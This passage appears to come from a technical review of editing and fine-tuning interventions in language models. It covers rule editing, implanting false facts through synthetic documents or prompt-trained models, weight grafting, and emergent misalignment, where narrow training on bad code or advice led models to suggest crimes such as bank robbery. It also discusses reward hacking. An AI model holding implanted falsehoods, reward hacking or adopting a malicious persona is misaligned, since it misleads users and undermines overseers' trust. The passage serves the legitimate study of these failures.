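The failures on their logical tests are harder to attribute to editing. After an edit, the transformer assigned a high probability to the new sentence but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". The average error on this test was already large before the edit, at 0.40, and rose to 0.52 afterwards. The transformer had memorised sentences containing "true", "not" and "or", apparently without learning what the words mean, and a larger model might do better.

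### Rules in three forms

A mathematical rule determines the answer to every worked example, whereas being a film producer doesn't determine where someone studied. Wang and colleagues relied on this property of rules in RuleEdit-200, their set of 200 rules, each expressed as a formula, a description and a worked instance. MEMIT had scored badly for consistency on this set. Their causal tracing pointed to earlier layers for formulas and descriptions than for instances, so they designed an editor called Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE). It makes one shared update to the early layers for the formula and description, and another to the middle layers for the instance.

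The researchers tested DMLE on four models with six to eight billion weights. Compared with the strongest alternative, which states the new rule in the prompt, DMLE raised the score for applying the rule to numerical examples by an average of 13.91 percentage points and the score for consistency across the three forms by 50.19 points.

An experiment on two of the models shows where the improvement comes from. These are the results for Qwen2-7B, alongside those for MEMIT:

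| Edit | Consistency across forms | Numerical examples |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| All three forms, separate updates, same layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| All three forms, one joint update, same layers | 84.3% | 51.4% |
| All three forms, separate updates, different layers | 84.9% | 63.9% |
| DMLE | 87.6% | 64.6% |

DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT on consistency. Editing all three forms is enough to gain 63 of those points, even with separate updates in the usual layers. Using a single joint update adds less than 2 points. The layers suggested by tracing matter more for numerical examples, where moving the instance update to the middle of the network adds about 13 points.

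Wang and colleagues give the editor a target for each form of the rule. For the geometric mean, the targets include the false formula, the false description and the worked line G = √(16+9) = 5. The high consistency score therefore shows that several updates can coexist in one network and agree with each other, but not that a change to the formula spreads to the other forms. To test for spread, one would edit only the formula and then ask for worked examples. MEMIT edited the forms independently and scored poorly, which suggests that the change would spread little.

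The tests on new numbers are stronger evidence because the editor never received those answers. But in the geometric-mean example that Wang and colleagues print, the false rule gives 5 as the mean of 12 and 13, and 5 was also the number in the editor's target. The edited GPT-J did write √(12+13) before its answer, which suggests that it substituted the new numbers. A second example, which uses the false law of refraction n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂, is more convincing. Given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the edited model correctly gave sin θ₂ as 0.2.

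The tracing result is also weaker support for separate storage than it looks. The prompts for the three forms differ in wording and in the kind of answer required, since a formula ends in symbols and an instance ends in a number that the model has to calculate. The later peak for instances could reflect that calculation rather than where the rule is stored. The 1,000 traces per form came from 200 prompts repeated five times, so they provide less evidence than traces from 1,000 different prompts would.

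GPT-J may not have had a coherent rule to revise. Before the edit, it gave the formula for the geometric mean once as a × b and once, correctly, as the square root of the product. It gave the geometric mean of 3 and 4 as 3.5, which is their ordinary average, and that of 12 and 13 as 156, which is their product. If its formulas and answers already disagreed this much, an edit that leaves them disagreeing hasn't broken up a unified rule.

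### Training on documents that assume a false fact

Fine-tuning on ordinary text gives a model much more to learn from than three targets. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and news reports that treat a false fact as true, and researchers train another model to predict this text. Slocum and colleagues compared the method with AlphaEdit and with prompting on 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Some facts were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were subtle technical errors, and some, like the cube law of gravity, were obviously false.

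For each fact, they trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive instructions and kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they split a long description of each fact into single-sentence edits. They then measured what they call belief depth in three ways.

The tests of generality required the model to use the fact without mentioning it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents did well, though less so on egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, much as MEMIT did with the forms of a rule.

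To test how robust the implanted beliefs were, the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text, or had another model argue with it for four turns. The model often gave up beliefs implanted by prompting but kept most of those implanted by synthetic documents, again except for some egregious ones. A 32-billion-weight model gave up its implanted beliefs no more often when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens than when it answered at once.

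The third test used probes. A probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions to separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, after both prompting and document training. Slocum and colleagues also put 20 false and 20 true facts into a model with eight billion weights and used a stricter probe, which searched for any direction that separated the two groups. It identified most of the false facts but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a false fact this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that difference.

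Document training therefore produced the most connected change of the three methods, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. AlphaEdit received a list of short sentences and changed selected MLP matrices, whereas the documents supplied the fact in thousands of contexts. Slocum and colleagues found that document variety mattered a great deal, since training on paraphrases of one description generalised less well. A fairer test would give both methods the same range of statements.

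### A law of gravity for some occasions

The change in the gravity model was far-reaching but incomplete. The cube law affected the model's answers to physics problems and its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The model still rejected the law when asked to criticise it.

The model seems to have kept the old square law instead of replacing it everywhere with the cube law, with the wording of the request determining which law it used. In the terms of Hase and colleagues, the training may have taught the model to write as an author who accepts the cube law, while a request for criticism brings back an author who doesn't. Alternatively, the model may have a single set of beliefs in which the new law is weaker than the old one. It may also have a general tendency to object to whatever looks most unusual, because the request assumes that the text contains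 an error. Asking the same model to criticise a text that states the correct square law would help to distinguish between these explanations. If it called that law false too, its answer would reflect the request more than any lasting belief about gravity.

The model's consistent answers also have a simpler explanation than joint revision. Slocum and colleagues first described a world in which the false fact holds, including background and likely implications, partly to settle questions such as whether the Earth's year changes. The training documents followed this description. When the trained model states a consequence correctly, it may have inferred it from the new law or learned it directly from the documents. If it learned the law and its consequences from separate passages, they could be separable updates that agree, like the three forms in RuleEdit-200. To test this, one could remove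 every document that mentions the length of a planet's year, repeat the training, and ask the model how long a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes to complete an orbit.

### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, partly avoid this problem. They trained a single model to accept any fact stated in a marked field at the start of its prompt. Each training document followed a prompt that stated the document's false fact. They then tested the model on facts for which it had seen no documents, so it couldn't have memorised those facts' consequences.

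One such fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believes this should give a high altitude when asked about the elevation of Canada's capital. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that met both conditions rose from 9% without training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

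The model did almost as well as separate models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, on questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates. It did less well on facts about events after its original training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. It was also more likely than the separate models to give up a fact when challenged.

This experiment is better evidence that a model can derive consequences from a changed fact. With the weights fixed, putting a different sentence in the prompt changes many related answers, and removing the sentence restores them. The experiment can't show that a change to the weights would spread similarly, because a fact in the prompt is available at every later step of the computation, while the model first has to retrieve a fact stored in its weights. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts,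 and belief rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal activity would lead to if it passed straight to the output. They counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's readings of the middle layers. In the original model, many of these words appeared when it read a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false facts in the marked field than for true ones. This rules out one obvious sign of disbelief, although the model could represent its doubts in a form that the word list misses. Further training with a reward for not citing the prompt raised the belief rate again, but they caution that it may only have taught the model not to mention its source.

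Implanting facts through the weights also had a side effect. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. The model that took its facts from the prompt mostly kept this ability. Training on one falsehood can therefore weaken a general distinction between what exists and what doesn't, even where that falsehood is irrelevant.

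*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether an implanted belief changes what a model learns next. Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how developers score their work, can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. One hypothesis is that the model takes its own cheating as a sign of bad character. The study trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as helpful because it reveals flaws developers can fix. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Either the new belief was too shallow to affect later training, as the title suggests, or the misbehaviour spreads by a route that doesn't depend on what the model believes about cheating. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would need to implant a belief that passes the tests of depth before the reward hacking begins, then check afterwards that the belief is still there.

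## Moving fine-tuned weights and directions between models

Researchers can add new knowledge to a model by editing it or training it on documents. They can also take a fine-tuned model, copy some of its changed weights or a direction in its activation space into the model it was fine-tuned from, and measure how much of the new behaviour transfers.

### Grafting a set of weights and its complement

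Panigrahi and colleagues introduced weight grafting in 2023 to locate skills in fine-tuned language models. They looked for a small set of weights that would carry a fine-tuned model's performance on language tests over to the original model. Write θ_pre for the original weights, θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones and γ for a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone. The grafted model is

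θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ∘ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Copying a set of weights S tests whether S is sufficient for the new behaviour. Copying the complement, which is every changed weight outside S, tests whether S is necessary. If the behaviour fails to appear, the rest of the change can't produce it without S. Together with the original and the fully tuned model, these two grafts supply the four runs that an interaction term needs. Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 0 to 100:

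| S alone | Complement alone | Verdict on S | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Sufficient and necessary | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | Sufficient but not necessary | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | Necessary but not sufficient | 100 |

### Two ways to recall a co-star

A fixed mask can't show at which point in a sentence a model uses its new weights. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) let the mask change from token to token, which they call dynamic weight grafting. The model can read a name with its fine-tuned weights, for example, and the rest of the sentence with its original ones. Grafting a component changes only what that component computes from the residual stream it receives, whereas activation patching overwrites everything that earlier layers have written at a position.

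They invented 1,000 films, each starring two real actors, and wrote ten short texts about each film. In one film, Robson Green appears with Paige Turco. They trained four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on these texts and asked them to complete sentences such as "Robson Green starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely tokens.

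| Where the model used its tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Near zero |
| First actor's name | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token | 53% in Gemma |
| First actor's name and last token | All or nearly all of the tuned model's accuracy |
| Everywhere except those two places | Near zero |

The models therefore have two routes to the answer. In *enrichment*, the tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model reads the first actor's name, and the original weights can retrieve it at the last token. In *recall*, the tuned weights at the last token produce the co-star even though the original weights processed the name. The last two rows of the table show that tuned weights at the other positions contribute almost nothing, whether or not the name and the last token also use them.

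The two routes depend on each other. In Gemma, accuracy was 53% with tuned weights at the last token only, near zero with them at every other position, and 100% with them at all positions. The interaction therefore accounts for about 47 points of accuracy, which require tuned weights both at the last token and earlier in the sentence.

This average can hide opposite patterns in individual facts. A fact's interaction is +1 if it needs both routes, −1 if either route is enough, and 0 if only one of the routes works. The average is therefore the share of facts that need both routes minus the share for which either is enough. If these shares are equal, the average is zero even though the routes interact in all of those facts. Nief and colleagues report that a single route is sufficient for some facts, but their averages don't show how often either route would have been enough for the same fact.

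When either route alone is enough to produce the effect, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. As with the two attention heads that could each supply "Paris", removing one route from the tuned model changes nothing, which suggests that neither deserves credit, but adding one to the original model produces the full effect, which suggests that each deserves all of it. The Shapley value gives each route half the credit, but further experiments on the network wouldn't show that any other split is more correct.

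A language model that has learned that A starred with B often fails to name A when asked who starred with B. The researchers used this known weakness to find the components behind recall. They trained one copy of a model on both orders of the names and another on only one, then grafted weights from the first copy into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting just the MLPs and attention output matrices recovered nearly as much accuracy as grafting the full attention and MLP layers. Leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

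Attention weights from a model that was never trained on a fact could still help to recall it. Nief and colleagues combined the original model with parts of two fine-tuned ones. The model trained on the films being tested supplied the attention output matrices and MLPs at the last token. The other, trained on similar sentences about different films, supplied the rest of the attention weights at the first actor's name and at the last token. The combination reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Training seems to have taught the models both a general way of looking up co-stars and the particular pairs, and an explanation based on training data would trace the two to different sentences.

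The single routes look weaker under stricter scoring and after gentler fine-tuning. Grafted models sometimes assigned most of their probability to common words such as "the", so some failures may come from mixing two sets of weights, even where the information was present.

### Transplants between image models

That kind of mismatch matters more when fine-tuning changes several groups of weights at once. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) studies it in image models. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In a diffusion transformer, patches of the image take the place of tokens. The query and key weights (QK) set how much attention each patch pays to the others, and the value and output weights (VO) determine what information attention passes on. MLPs then process each patch separately.

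Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each of three face-generating models separately on stylised portraits, animal faces and a second collection of face photographs. They trained QK, VO and the MLPs together, copied some of the updates back into the original model, and generated images from the same starting noise. In all nine cases, the QK update left the images closer to the original model's output, while the VO and MLP updates together moved them closer to the fully tuned model's. The MLP update alone was usually not enough to do this.

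Part of this contrast comes from the size of the updates. The combined VO and MLP updates were about 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as the QK update. When Kang and colleagues scaled them down to the size of the QK update, the resulting images were closer to the tuned model's images in only two of nine cases, though in every case they resembled the tuned model's images more than the QK images did. The new style therefore lies mostly in the VO and MLP updates at their trained sizes, but a QK update as large as theirs might be nearly as effective.

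Kang and colleagues also measured how accurately each combination removed noise from real images of the new kind. Since they had trained only these three groups of weights, their figures are enough to calculate an interaction. For animal faces, the changes in error relative to the original model are:

| Model | QK alone | VO and MLP | All three | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-pixel | −0.5% | −14.8% | −18.8% | −3.5% |
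| 128-pixel | +0.2% | −10.1% | −15.9% | −5.9% |
| 256-pixel | −3.7% | −13.7% | −16.5% | +0.8% |

A negative interaction means that the updates together reduce the error by more than the sum of their separate effects. Across the three image collections, the interaction accounted for 18 to 48% of the improvement in the two smaller models. In the largest model, which works on a compressed version of the image, the separate effects added up to only 3 to 12% more than the total improvement, so the updates were close to separable. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run.

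In five of the six comparisons with the smaller models, copying the QK update alone slightly increased the error, yet adding it to the other updates always helped. This can happen when parts have adapted to each other. In the earlier example of a probe that stopped working, training moved a signal from the first number in a vector to the second, and the next layer changed to match. Copying only one change would leave the next layer reading a position without the signal. A failed transplant therefore doesn't show that the transplanted part was useless in its original model.

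Removing an update is also different from training without it. Kang and colleagues separately fine-tuned the three models on a small set of artistic portraits, with the same number of trainable values each time. They measured how far the generated images were from real ones using FID, where lower is better. In the largest model, training only QK gave 80.2, training all three groups gave 75.4, and training VO and the MLPs with QK frozen gave 75.2. When QK is frozen from the start, the other weights can adapt to the original QK, whereas in a jointly trained model they have already adapted to the updated QK.

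### Narrow training with broad effects

A small change in weights can also affect far more behaviour than the training data covered. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

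Turner and colleagues showed that very small adapters are enough. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable update of low rank. With rank one, a layer that computed Wx now computes

Wx + b(a·x)

where a and b are vectors. The adapter always writes in the direction b, and a·x determines how strongly.

Suppose the first number in x is 1 when the user wants advice, and the second is 1 when the subject is medical. A request for medical advice is (1, 1), and a request for financial advice is (1, 0). With a = (0, 1), the adapter affects only the medical answers. With a = (1, 0), it affects both equally. Training only on medical requests can't distinguish between these two adapters, because a·x is 1 for both. If b causes later layers to produce text typical of a malicious character, the second adapter also makes the financial advice malicious.

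Separately trained models seem to develop similar directions. According to Haseeb and Tahir (2026), Soligo and colleagues found this in 2025 and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share attention heads. They trained three copies of a model with three billion weights on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

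They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
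| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but only about two fifths in the medical one. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On average, another model's outputs restored 59 to 119% of these heads' effect on the preference for misaligned over aligned answers, so the heads function similarly in all three models.

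This is good evidence that the misaligned behaviour passes through these heads. It doesn't show that the behaviour comes from changes to the heads themselves, because their outputs also reflect changes in earlier layers. Grafting only the heads' own adapter weights would test that. The models also had the same starting point, and the replacement test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

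### One persona or several mechanisms

To find out what the shared directions represent, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They tested the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. They suggest that the model learned many characters in its original training, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

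The other nine directions are distinct from the toxic persona direction. Steering along the toxic persona direction produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas steering along a direction linked to satire did produce more errors. Compared with training on subtly bad advice, training on obviously bad advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more strongly and led to more absurd answers. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering along any single direction.

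In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Steering one feature in the largest model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. This shows how strongly the feature can affect the model's answers, but not how much of the fine-tuning's effect passes through it, because the researchers could push the feature further than fine-tuning had.

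In a smaller Gemma model, turning one feature down reduced misalignment to about 1% after medical, legal or security training. But in two of the four models, turning down the feature that most strongly induced misalignment didn't consistently remove it across the three kinds of training. Vetter and colleagues conclude that suppression works best when the feature causes misalignment in the same way that fine-tuning did, which implies that misalignment can arise in more than one way.

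Misalignment may also involve reduced activity in some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature linked to explanatory content had the largest drop in activity in misaligned models relative to control models. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%. Vetter and colleagues found a similar feature in Llama, where it lowered the misalignment rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

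They also looked for training text that could activate the harmful features. From a million web documents, they selected those that activated such a feature most. Many were about villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on tidied versions of these documents produced little coherent misalignment. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate of coherent misalignment in the largest model reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributes, but only in a suitable form. It is still unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text makes the difference.

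### Local update or joint revision?

A rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix is a local update, formed from the outer product of two vectors, a and b. If the matrix counts as one component, the update is a single change, with no other change to interact with. If a and b count as separate parts, they are completely joint, because the adapter adds nothing when either is zero. Haseeb and Tahir, and Vetter and colleagues, trained less local adapters, with rank 32, in the attention and MLPs of every layer. Neither study grafted parts of its adapters separately, so whether those parts are separable remains open.

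The change in representations is concentrated in a few directions, as Kassem and colleagues also found with crosscoders, but nobody has established how those directions combine. Weakening the toxic persona can remove most of the misalignment, and so can strengthening the assistant feature. One possible explanation is that misalignment requires both a stronger toxic persona and a weaker assistant, so undoing either change is enough. The two changes would then form a joint revision. Another is that a strong push along either direction overrides the other. One could test these explanations by returning each feature exactly to its level before fine-tuning, first singly and then together, instead of pushing it as far as possible.

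Bad code and malicious answers to other questions have a common cause, but this doesn't make them a joint revision, and the two behaviours can be partly separated. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%. By the end of this retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment more thoroughly than the insecure coding. The separation is less clear in Arora and colleagues' tests of restored weight changes, where bad medical answers and bad answers on other subjects returned together.

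The speed of such recoveries may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths while keeping the content, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. Repeating the health-advice experiment with answers of matched length would show whether the good advice itself suppressed the broad misbehaviour.
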